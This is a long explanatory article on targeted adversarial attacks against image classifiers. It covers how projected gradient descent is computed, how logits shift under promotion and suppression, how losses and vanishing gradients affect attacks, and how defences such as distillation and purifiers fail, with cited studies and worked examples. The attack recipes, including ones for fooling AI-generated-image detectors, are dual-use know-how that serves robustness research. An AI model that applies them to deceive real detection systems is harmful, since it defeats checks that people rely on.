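# How targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers succeed and fail

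## What a targeted attack is and how it is computed

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial attack changes the picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. The attack is *targeted* when the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the classifier should return, such as "ostrich" for a photograph of a bus. Researchers have studied such attacks on neural networks since 2013, partly because someone might use them against a working system and partly to measure how a classifier behaves on its worst inputs.

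### From pixels to a label

The network receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, contains colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, the usual collection of larger photographs, has 1,000 classes.

The network uses these numbers to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the outputs add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. Logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "fox" become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit because softmax preserves the order of the classes.

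An attacker who wants "dog" can therefore track a single quantity, the margin, which is the target class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. Here the margin is 3 − 5 = −2, and the attack succeeds once it is positive. The attacker can increase it by raising the "dog" logit (promotion) or lowering the "cat" logit (suppression), although suppression alone may leave "fox" as the top class.

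Geometrically, every possible CIFAR-10 image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. The classifier picks the class with the largest logit, which divides the space into one region per class. A decision boundary is where two classes tie for the largest logit. An attack moves the image across a boundary, and a targeted attack must end in the target class's region, however far away it is.

### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

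An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any label except the correct one, while a targeted attack requires one chosen incorrect label. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, write both as the same problem with different sets of acceptable labels. Every targeted success is therefore an untargeted success, but not every untargeted success is a targeted one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack for each class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

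Evaluators also use targeted attacks to measure untargeted success. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) steer the search towards a chosen class but count any misclassification as a success. The resulting rate differs from the targeted success rate, which counts only the images that receive the target label.

### The problem and its budget

Let x be the image, δ the perturbation added to it and t the target class. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, state the attacker's problem like this:

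minimise L(x + δ, t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

L is the loss, a number that falls as the network comes closer to classifying the image as t. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the target's probability. Another common choice is the negative of the margin. The first constraint keeps the perturbation within the budget ε, and the second keeps all d pixel values in the valid range for an image. An untargeted attack replaces t with the correct class and flips the sign of L.

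The subscript p specifies the norm used to measure the perturbation. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common budget is 8/255 under L-infinity. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget allows any number of values to change by up to 8 levels each, about 3% of the range. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by the full amount, the L2 norm is about 1.74. Changing one value from its minimum to its maximum gives a smaller L2 norm, 1, but the L-infinity norm is also 1, far above 8/255.

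The budget is a rough proxy for whether the altered image still looks like the same picture. If it reaches half the range of pixel values, the attacker can turn every picture into the same flat grey, and no classifier could tell them apart. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a classifier that fails within such a budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Researchers still use these budgets. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports that five detectors of AI-generated images collapsed under an attack at 8/255.

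### From the first attacks to projected gradient descent

The first attack on deep networks was targeted. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest L2 perturbation that produced a chosen label. Solving that directly is hard, so they used a general-purpose optimiser, L-BFGS, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for that label, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest successful change. With this method they made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label a series of very different photographs "ostrich". Random noise was far less effective at fooling networks. Many of their altered images also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data.

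In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. Moving each of n pixel values by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and their expected effect is zero. They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same approach to work, and proposed the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of size ε along the sign of the loss's gradient. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method gave a simple softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% with ε = 0.25.

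A single long step is crude because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made it the standard attack for both testing and training classifiers with their 2017 paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They started PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no other attack relying only on the loss's gradients would do much better.

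### PGD line by line

For a targeted attack under L-infinity, one pass through the loop is

xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ − α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, t)) )

where ∇L is the gradient, α the step size and Π the projection back into the allowed set. The untargeted version has a plus sign and the correct class in place of t. In full, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose a starting point. It can be the image itself, the image plus random noise, or even a picture from the target class. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, adds noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε and, when measuring robustness, repeats the run from three such points, keeping the result that is worst for the classifier.
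2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The network's weights stay fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves for training, gives one number per pixel value: how fast the loss would rise if that value rose.
3. Take a step. Under L-infinity only the gradient's sign counts, and every value with a nonzero gradient moves by α. Under L2 the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.
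4. Project. Under L-infinity this means clipping each value to within ε of the original and then to the range from 0 to 1. Under L2, a perturbation that has grown too long shrinks back to length ε before the clipping.
5. Stop or repeat. Most runs have a fixed number of steps; a run can also end as soon as the margin turns positive.
6. Return an image. It should be the best one on the whole path, which is not always the last.

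For example, a pixel with a value of 100 on the scale of 0 to 255 can range from 92 to 108 if the budget is 8. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is negative, raising the value lowers the loss. With a step of 2, the first step raises the value to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection brings back to 108. The value stays there until the gradient changes sign.

Step size and step count should be chosen together. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against attacks of 7 steps of size 2, with a budget of 8. When they compared different budgets ε, they took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100 each. These total 2.5ε, enough to cross the allowed box, which is 2ε wide, from any starting point. Durgule uses 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking any such choice by doubling the number of steps. If more attacks succeed, the original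 run was too short.

Pintor and colleagues trace known failures to particular lines of a loop like this one. Other failures come from the choice of target and budget, which is made before the loop starts.

| Part of the attack | How failure enters there |
|---|---|
| Loss | It goes flat while the margin is still negative, or it rewards an outcome the attacker has no use for |
| Gradient | A component without a usable derivative, or randomness inside the model, makes the gradient zero or misleading |
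| Step | Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size, end the run before the loss has settled |
| Target | The chosen class lies far from this image, though other wrong classes may lie close |
| Constraint | The budget, or an extra demand on the perturbation's shape, rules out every image with the target label |
| Model | The gradients come from a different network, or from a copy of the right one with part of its defence missing |

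### What the attacker has access to

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the architecture and weights of the model under attack, called the victim, and can compute the gradients that PGD needs. An attacker without this access can run PGD on another network, called the surrogate, and submit the resulting image to the victim. If the attack succeeds there too, it is said to transfer. The attacker can also query the victim and use its outputs. If these include probabilities, the attacker can estimate a gradient by making small changes to the image and measuring how the probabilities change. If the victim returns only a label, methods such as the Boundary Attack move along the decision boundary towards the original image, which takes many more queries. The taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also has separate headings for white-box attacks, black-box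 attacks and transferability.

White-box attacks can be much stronger than attacks computed on another network. Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network against seven-step untargeted PGD. Its robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly) was 50.0% under the white-box attack, 64.2% when the images were computed on a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they were computed on a copy trained only on ordinary images. With no attack, its accuracy was 87.3%.

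Evaluators still concentrate on the white-box case. Carlini and colleagues argue that a classifier that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but that the reverse is not true. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which says that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. Sometimes the attacker already has the model. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) concerns detectors that test how well a generator's own autoencoder, the part that compresses and rebuilds images, can reproduce a picture. An attacker who made the picture with that generator and has its autoencoder therefore has white-box access.

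### Why a failed attack is hard to interpret

Random testing is unlikely to find rare errors. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, Carlini and colleagues calculate, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. An attack searches for the failure deliberately, and a single adversarial image within the budget proves that the classifier is vulnerable there. If the attack finds no such image, either none exists or the search was inadequate, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure. Scionis and colleagues point out that AutoAttack, the set of four attacks behind the field's best-known ranking, offers no way to tell a strong defence from a weak attack.

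A network that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's probabilities, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later attacked the same kind of network and succeeded 100% of the time. Mądry and colleagues had a similar problem with their own MNIST network. PGD found no adversarial images even at an L2 budget of 4.5, although changes that large could alter which digit a person reads. The network was much more vulnerable to an attack that uses only the predicted label. Mądry and colleagues suspected gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to the attacker but adversarial images still exist.

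Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined a defence that gives each class a second, "dummy" output. Training steers attacked images into the dummy of their correct class, which counts as the correct label. An attack that only pushes an image away from the correct class's logit moves it into that dummy, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Under AutoAttack, the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 58.61% for a perturbation budget of 8/255. Yu and colleagues reduced it to 29.52% with a loss that pushed away from both outputs.

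Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) describe a way to test the attack itself in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They keep all of a classifier's layers except the last, which they replace with a new two-class output. They train this output to give one label to the image and its close surroundings, and the other to sample points at the edge of the budget. This guarantees that an adversarial image exists, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support any claim about the original classifier. They also try random sampling to check that the planted images are not too easy to find. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this test. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two.

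## Full fooling, suppression and the outcomes between them

A success rate records only whether each attack worked. When a targeted attack fails, it makes sense to examine the logits of the altered image, which also show how close the attack came to succeeding and which class scored highest instead of the target.

### Five outcomes for one photograph

Suppose a classifier has three classes, dog, fox and teapot, and gives a photograph of a dog the logits 8, 6 and 1. The source class is dog, and the attacker wants "teapot". The teapot's probability is about 0.0008, so the cross-entropy loss is 7.1, and the margin is 1 − 8 = −7. An attack can end in five ways.

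| Outcome | Logits (dog, fox, teapot) | Label | Margin | Teapot's probability | Loss | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target wins by a wide margin | (3, 4, 9) | teapot | 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
| The target barely wins | (5, 5.8, 6) | teapot | 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| The source falls and a third class wins | (5, 6, 4) | fox | −2 | 0.09 | 2.4 | no | yes |
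| The source weakens and still wins | (6.5, 6, 3) | dog | −3.5 | 0.02 | 4.0 | no | no |
| Almost nothing moves | (7.9, 6, 1.1) | dog | −6.8 | 0.001 | 6.9 | no | no |

The logits (3, 4, 9) show full fooling because the dog's score has dropped sharply and the teapot leads by 5. A lead of 0.2 would count equally in a success rate, but rounding the pixel values to whole numbers to save the image as a file might undo it.

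The label is now "fox" because the dog's logit has fallen below the fox's, which has not changed. This result is the easiest to misread. The teapot's probability has risen more than a hundredfold and the loss has fallen by two thirds, so an attacker who watches only the loss would think the attack was nearly done.

Suppressing the source class is not enough if another class still outranks the target. If the dog's logit dropped to 5 and nothing else changed, the loss would be 5.3. If it dropped without limit, the teapot's probability would approach 1/(1 + e⁵), about 0.007, and the loss would approach 5.0, because the fox's logit would still be 5 higher than the teapot's. The attacker has to raise the teapot's logit or use a loss that also lowers the logits of other competing classes, such as the fox.

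An object detector reports an object only when its confidence passes a threshold, so an attacker can make objects disappear by pushing every confidence score below that threshold, without raising the score of any wrong class. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) removed 99.6% of YOLOv3-tiny's detections this way with a perturbation budget of 8/255, but one detector built from spiking neurons kept 71% of its detections, nearly all of them wrong.

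Telling promotion from suppression requires comparing the raw logits before and after an attack, because different logits can produce the same probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so (3, 4, 9) and (8, 9, 14) give identical probabilities. Compared with the original (8, 6, 1), however, the dog's logit has fallen by 5 in the first case and has not changed in the second.

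### How the logits move when an attack succeeds

Xuan, Zhu and Li made this comparison in *Advancing Adversarial Robustness Through Adversarial Logit Update* (2024). They distinguish three ways in which a wrong class can overtake the source class:

- The source class's logit falls and the winner's rises, as in (3, 4, 9).
- The source class's logit falls steeply while the winner's stays level or slips a little, as when the fox won.
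- The source class's logit holds or even rises, but the winner's rises much more. This is rare.

In 99.69% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10, the source class's logit dropped the most. The logits of classes other than the source and the winner changed only slightly. Suppression therefore almost always occurs, but the 99.69% figure does not show that it contributes more to the attack's success than the rise in the winner's logit. In (3, 4, 9), for example, the dog's logit has the largest drop, 5 points, but the teapot's has risen by 8.

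Xuan and colleagues built a defence on this regularity. A second network, the purifier, tries to remove the perturbation, and the defence returns the class whose logit rises most from the attacked image to the purified one. If purification turned (3, 4, 9) back into (8, 6, 1), the dog would gain 5 and the fox 2, so the answer would be "dog". With a simple denoising network as the purifier, labelling the purified image in the usual way gave 18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, while comparing logits gave 70%. The method works only if the attack has suppressed the source class. They acknowledge that an attacker can add a penalty to avoid the usual pattern, although in their experiments this took more computation and succeeded less often. They also found that an attack designed for defences without usable gradients can stop their purifier, an autoencoder, from recovering the clean image.

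### Which parts of a perturbation promote and which suppress

In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) removed the perturbation one region at a time to measure where in the image the promotion or suppression comes from, which the logits of the whole image do not show. They examined 5,000 adversarial ImageNet images, made with four attacks on two networks, ResNet-v2-101 and Inception-v3. One attack, an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, changes nearly every pixel value. The Carlini–Wagner attack penalises the perturbation's norm. EAD adds a penalty that leaves many values untouched, and Str-attack concentrates the changes in groups of neighbouring pixels.

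The procedure starts from an image that already receives the target label.

1. Divide the image into squares of 13 by 13 pixels.
2. Restore one square to its original pixel values and leave the perturbation everywhere else.
3. Run the network again. Record how much the source class's logit rises (d₀) and how much the target class's logit falls (dₜ). Replace any negative change with a small positive number.
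4. Compute the promotion-suppression ratio, r = log₂(dₜ / d₀).
5. Put the perturbation back and go on to the next square.

Because the logarithm has base 2, an r of 1 means that restoring the square lowers the target class's logit twice as much as it raises the source class's. Xu and colleagues call a square promotion-dominated if r is above 1, suppression-dominated if r is below −1, and balanced if r is in between. If restoring one square of the fully fooled photograph changes its logits from (3, 4, 9) to (3.2, 4, 8.2), then d₀ is 0.2, dₜ is 0.8 and r is 2, so that square mainly promoted "teapot". The sum d₀ + dₜ measures how much the square matters overall.

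The Carlini–Wagner attack made the classifier label a photograph of a badger "computer", and most squares in that image were promotion-dominated. The squares whose pixels changed most also tended to affect the logits most. Across the 5,000 images, this correlation was strongest for Str-attack and weakest for the iterated sign method, which changes pixels by equal steps regardless of how much they affect the logits.

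Much of a perturbation was unnecessary. Xu and colleagues reran the attacks after excluding the squares with the least effect, which together accounted for about 30% of the total. On ResNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack then changed about 21,000 pixel values instead of 268,000. It still succeeded every time, and the average L2 norm of the perturbation rose only from 0.70 to 0.73.

The ratio has several limitations. It uses only two logits, so a square that mainly lowers the fox logit would seem unimportant. If the whole perturbation raised every logit by the same amount, the ratio would count this as promotion even though no probability would change. Each measurement also removes one square and leaves the others in place, and in a nonlinear network the effects of the individual squares need not add up to the effect of the whole perturbation. The method also needs an image that the network already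 assigns the target label, so its results describe successful attacks and not the failures in the lower rows of the table.

### Where the promotion and suppression fall in the picture

Xu and colleagues then compared the squares with class activation maps, which show how strongly each part of an image counts towards a given class. The suppression-dominated squares lay mostly where the original photograph's map for the source class was strongest, and the promotion-dominated squares lay where the attacked image's map for the target class was strongest. When the attack turned a Japanese spaniel into "bullfrog", suppression was concentrated on the dog's face. When the target for the same photograph was changed to "acoustic guitar" or "desktop computer", the promotion moved elsewhere. Where the two maps overlapped, as they did for bald eagles attacked towards "hen", the squares were balanced,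 since changing the same pixels could both lower the source logit and raise the target logit.

To measure how well each perturbation matched its map, they marked the strongest 30% of the map and divided the L2 norm of the perturbation inside that region by the norm of the whole perturbation. A value near 1 means nearly all the change falls inside the region. Str-attack scored highest and the iterated sign method lowest. Two other ways of drawing the maps gave similar results.

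The source class's half of this match is more informative than the target class's, because the source class's map comes from the untouched photograph and the attack could not have influenced it. The target class's map comes from the attacked image. A perturbation that raises the target's logit tends to strengthen that map where it acts, so some agreement between the perturbation and the map is expected. When Xu and colleagues confined the perturbation to the source class's region, the attack needed a much larger one, which supports the view that promoting the target class depends on other parts of the picture.

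### Promotion and suppression inside the network

In the same study, Xu and colleagues examined individual units of another network, ResNet-152. A unit is one channel of a layer, and its output is a map of activations across the image. Network dissection compares these maps with photographs in which people have labelled every pixel with concepts such as colours, materials, parts and objects. It divides the overlap between a unit's most active area and a concept's pixels by the total area the two cover. They counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if this value exceeded 0.04.

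One experiment attacked labelled photographs with untargeted PGD and ranked the units by how much their active areas changed. The most sensitive units matched human concepts better than randomly chosen units did. The difference was statistically significant in most of the layers and group sizes tested, and was clearest in the deep layers, where detectors for objects and parts are common.

Two source–target pairs show what happened to particular detectors:

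- **Table lamp to studio couch.** In an early layer, the response of a detector for orange weakened. In the last group of layers, the detector for lamps weakened and the one for sofas became stronger.
- **Airliner to seashore.** The detector for blue responded to both versions, since sky and sea are both blue. The airplane detector weakened and the beach detector strengthened.

These examples show promotion and suppression inside the network, but there are only two. The statistical test used untargeted attacks, which have no chosen class to promote, so it supports the link between sensitive units and concepts but not the claim about target classes.

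Switching off the ten most sensitive units that matched a concept raised accuracy under 10-step PGD from 41.7% to 60.1%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 78.2% to 75.9%. Switching off ten random units did not help. Even with the sensitive units off, accuracy fell to 33.6% under 100-step PGD. It was still falling between 50 and 100 steps, so a longer attack would probably have lowered it further.

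### Attacks that copy another image's activations

An attacker can also aim at the inside of the network directly. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image x and a guide image g from another class, and looked for a small perturbation that made the network's activations for x resemble those for g:

minimise ‖φₖ(x + δ) − φₖ(g)‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10/255

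Here φₖ(x) is the list of activations at layer k. Because the formula contains no label, the attacker relies on the later layers to map similar activations to similar outputs and so return the guide's class.

The attack was tested on 100 random pairs of ImageNet images, using the penultimate layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. Of the altered images, 95% received the guide image's label, 5% received some other label, and none kept the source image's label. On several other networks, 97% to 100% received the guide's label. At CaffeNet's penultimate layer, the attack reduced the distance to the guide to 12% of its original value on average, compared with only 66% at an early layer.

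Matching activations displaces the source class more thoroughly than an ordinary attack on the label does. Sabour and colleagues measured the overlap between the original and altered images as the number of units active for both, divided by the number active for either. In the penultimate layer, the overlap was 12% after activation matching and 39% after a label attack. In the fifth convolutional layer, it was 33% and 70%, respectively. A label attack can therefore succeed even when much of the source image's activation pattern remains.

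Sabour and colleagues could match activations about as closely at the penultimate layer of a network with random orthonormal weights as in a trained network, so closeness to the guide is weak evidence of what a network has learned. The method worked less well on some small images and handwritten digits, which needed perturbations so large that traces of the guide became visible. The attack also often failed at CaffeNet's penultimate layer after the network was trained further on photographic styles, although matching the class scores still worked. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the new training had distorted the layer, so that distances in it no longer measured how alike two images were.

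### Why a close match can miss the target label

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues used a similar loss in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019). Their attack takes ten steps under L-infinity with a budget of 0.07, about 18/255. It chooses a single image of the target class, the one in a small collection whose activations are furthest from the source image's, and moves the source's activations towards it. They reported errors and target labels separately for the network on which they computed the attack:

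| Data and network | Attack | Any wrong label | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 | Activation matching | 100% | 99.76% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | Activation matching | 99.73% | 99.31% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | Activation matching | 98.1% | 20.08% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | Attack on the label, with momentum | 100% | 99.99% |

On ImageNet, activation matching sent about 78% of the images to a third class. The attack on the label almost always succeeded with the same budget, so images that the classifier would give the target label existed within that budget, but the activation loss led the search to other images.

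Inkawhich and colleagues suspect that the attack came close to the target image without entering the target class's region. The last layer of a classifier shows how this can happen. Each logit there is a weighted sum of activations, so write w_c for the weights of class c. Suppose the guide image's target logit leads that of a rival class j by m, and the attack stops at a distance ρ from the guide's activations. In the worst direction, this remaining distance reduces the lead by ρ·‖wₜ − wⱼ‖. The target label is certain only if

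ρ < m / ‖wₜ − wⱼ‖ for every rival class j

Suppose the source image's activations start 20 units from those of a teapot photograph. The photograph scores 1.5 higher for "teapot" than for "coffee mug", and the two classes' weights differ by a vector of length 1, so the boundary between the classes is 1.5 units from the photograph. An attack that covers 90% of the distance stops 2 units away and may end up in the region for "coffee mug", even though the activation loss has fallen by 90%. CIFAR-10 has nine other classes where the attack could end up, and ImageNet has 999. Inkawhich and colleagues also found no layer of their ImageNet network in which the classes were well separated, so a single target image may lie near a boundary or far from most of its class. They propose aiming at the average of several target images.

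The number of classes cannot be the whole explanation, because Sabour and colleagues reached the guide's label in 95% of cases on ImageNet with a smaller budget. They matched the layer just before the logits and ran up to 500 iterations of a general-purpose optimiser. Inkawhich and colleagues took ten steps and matched a layer about a third of the way through the network, chosen because its perturbations worked best on other models. The layers after it could still turn a small remaining difference into a different label. An attacker who sees many errors but few target labels should try a later layer, more steps or a term for the target's logit before concluding that the class can't be reached.

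### What recent interpretability work finds

Since 2025, researchers have examined attacked networks with tools that look for *features*, which are directions in activation space that each represent a property of the image. One such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of features.

Removing one feature usually does very little. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing eight selected features one at a time across the whole image lowered the correct class's logit by 0.098 on average and never changed the predicted class. This intervention changes activations rather than pixels, but the result matches the table's fourth outcome, in which the source class weakens but remains the predicted class. The evidence for a class seems to be spread over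 many features and image locations.

Adversarial perturbations change much more of a network's internal activity at once. *DeepProv* (2025) reports clear layer-by-layer differences between clean and attacked images in how strongly and how often neurons fire. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) used sparse autoencoders to count active features in ResNet18, with 100,000 images for each condition. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 features on average, while images attacked with PGD activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. Images attacked with the single-step fast gradient sign method activated only 128. In earlier stages, PGD raised the count by 10% to 40%.

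These counts do not separate features that support the target class from those that support other classes. An autoencoder might also need more features because attacked images produce activations unlike those it was trained on. A test on another model partly addresses this concern. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) replaced the activations of a CLIP image model with an autoencoder's reconstruction, one layer at a time. The model still misclassified at least 89% of the attacked images, so the reconstruction kept most of what made the attack work.

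Both of these papers explain attacks by superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The features cannot all be at right angles to one another, so activating one partly activates or suppresses others. This effect, called interference, affects whether a third class wins. If an attack moves the last layer's activations along wₜ − wₛ, from the source class's weights towards the target's, the logit of any other class j changes in proportion to wⱼ · (wₜ − wₛ).

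In the earlier example, the logits are 8 for dog, 6 for fox and 1 for teapot. If each class has a weight vector of length 1, and the dog's vector (wₛ) is at right angles to the teapot's (wₜ), a move of 4(wₜ − wₛ) lowers the dog's logit to 4 and raises the teapot's to 5. If the fox's vector is at right angles to both, its logit stays at 6 and the classifier predicts fox. If the fox's vector instead has a dot product of 0.8 with the dog's and 0.1 with the teapot's, it is similar enough to the dog's that suppressing the dog also suppresses the fox. The fox's logit falls from 6 to 3.2, and the classifier predicts teapot.

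Stevinson and colleagues tested for such side effects in vision transformers by forcing the activations through a narrow layer before the logits. In one attack that changed the prediction from truck to car, the perturbation also lowered "horse" and raised "ship". They used the formula to predict the side effects on every class except the source and target, then compared the predictions with each perturbation's estimated effect on those classes' logits. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. With ten dimensions, attacks acted mainly on the source and target classes, which fits the small changes Xuan and colleagues saw in other logits. On CIFAR-100, the correlation fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

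Interference therefore helps predict which other classes move, but its role in making image classifiers vulnerable is less certain. In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples once every class had its own dimension. In the vision transformers on CIFAR-10, widening the layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average interference from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples to exist but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause, but note that nobody can yet directly change the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on robustness.

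## Loss functions and where their gradients vanish

Each step of an attack follows the gradient of a loss, so the choice of loss determines how strongly the attack raises or lowers each logit. The gradient of cross-entropy, the usual choice, is almost zero at the start of an untargeted attack on a confident classifier, but in a targeted attack it becomes that small only after the classifier predicts the target class.

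### The gradient of cross-entropy

Let zᵢ be the logit of class i and pᵢ its probability. The cross-entropy loss for a class c is

L = −log p_c = −z_c + log Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The first term has derivative −1 with respect to z_c and 0 with respect to every other logit. The derivative of the second term with respect to zᵢ is e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ), which is just pᵢ. Together they give

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − 1 if i = c, and pᵢ otherwise

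An untargeted attack sets c to the source class s and raises L. A targeted attack sets c to the target class t and lowers L. The push on each logit, meaning the direction and strength with which the attack tries to move it, is therefore:

| Logit | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Source class s | −(1 − pₛ) | −pₛ |
| Target class t | +pₜ | +(1 − pₜ) |
| Any other class j | +pⱼ | −pⱼ |

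The dog photograph has logits of 8 for dog, 6 for fox and 1 for teapot, which give probabilities of 0.88, 0.12 and 0.0008. In an untargeted attack, the gradient is 0.12 downward on the dog logit, 0.12 upward on the fox logit and almost zero on the teapot logit. In an attack aimed at "teapot", it is 1.00 upward on the teapot logit, 0.88 downward on the dog logit and 0.12 downward on the fox logit. Once the targeted attack has reached logits of 3 for dog, 4 for fox and 9 for teapot, the gradient on the teapot logit is only 0.009.

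With two classes, the size of the push depends only on the target's margin m. It is 1/(1 + eᵐ) for the targeted attack and 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for the untargeted one:

| Target's margin | Untargeted gradient | Targeted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.000000002 | 1.00 |
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.9975 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.000000002 |

An attack starts near the top of this table and moves down. When the classifier is more confident, the attack starts in a higher row, where the gradient of the untargeted loss is smaller.

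The logarithm in the loss keeps the targeted gradient large at the start. An attacker who maximises the probability pₜ directly gets a gradient of pₜ(1 − pₜ), which is tiny when pₜ is near 0 or 1. For the teapot in the unmodified photograph, it is 0.0008. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives on MNIST with randomly chosen targets. In one set of runs, an objective built on the difference between two probabilities found adversarial images for only 44% of the originals, while the same difference between logits worked for all of them. Cross-entropy also worked every time, but its perturbations had an average L2 norm of 4.35, against 3.47 for the difference between logits. They attribute the larger perturbations to a gradient that averages about one millionth around the original image and grows to one half near the adversarial one. The gradient of pₜ does start small, but the gradient of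 −log pₜ is largest at the start, so the larger perturbations need another explanation.

### When a small gradient does harm

The size of a PGD step doesn't depend on the length of the gradient. A gradient of length 0.0025 produces the same step as one of length 1 in the same direction, but a shrinking gradient harms the attack in other ways.

One cause of vanishing gradients is rounding. Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, so a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 is rounded to 1. In the two-class case, a margin of about 17 is enough to make 1 − p exactly zero, where p is the winning class's probability. The losing class's probability stays above zero at larger margins, but rounds to zero at a margin of roughly 100. Every term of the untargeted gradient is then zero, so PGD doesn't change the image.

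Small gradients also distort the steps of optimisers that use the gradient's length, including some that add up gradients from earlier steps. The probabilities act as weights that determine which rival classes an attack pushes down, so they affect the gradient's direction as well as its size.

A network can cause the rounding problem without being any more robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that multiplying all logits by a constant leaves every label unchanged but makes the classifier look far more confident. When they ran 100 steps of PGD against a published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made the attack much more effective. An attacker can quickly test for the problem by counting the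 zeros in the gradient, then dividing the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000 to see whether robust accuracy falls.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation produced the same effect through training. It relies on a softmax with a temperature T, which divides each logit by T first:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
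2. Record the probabilities it gives for each training image at that temperature.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and put the second network to use.

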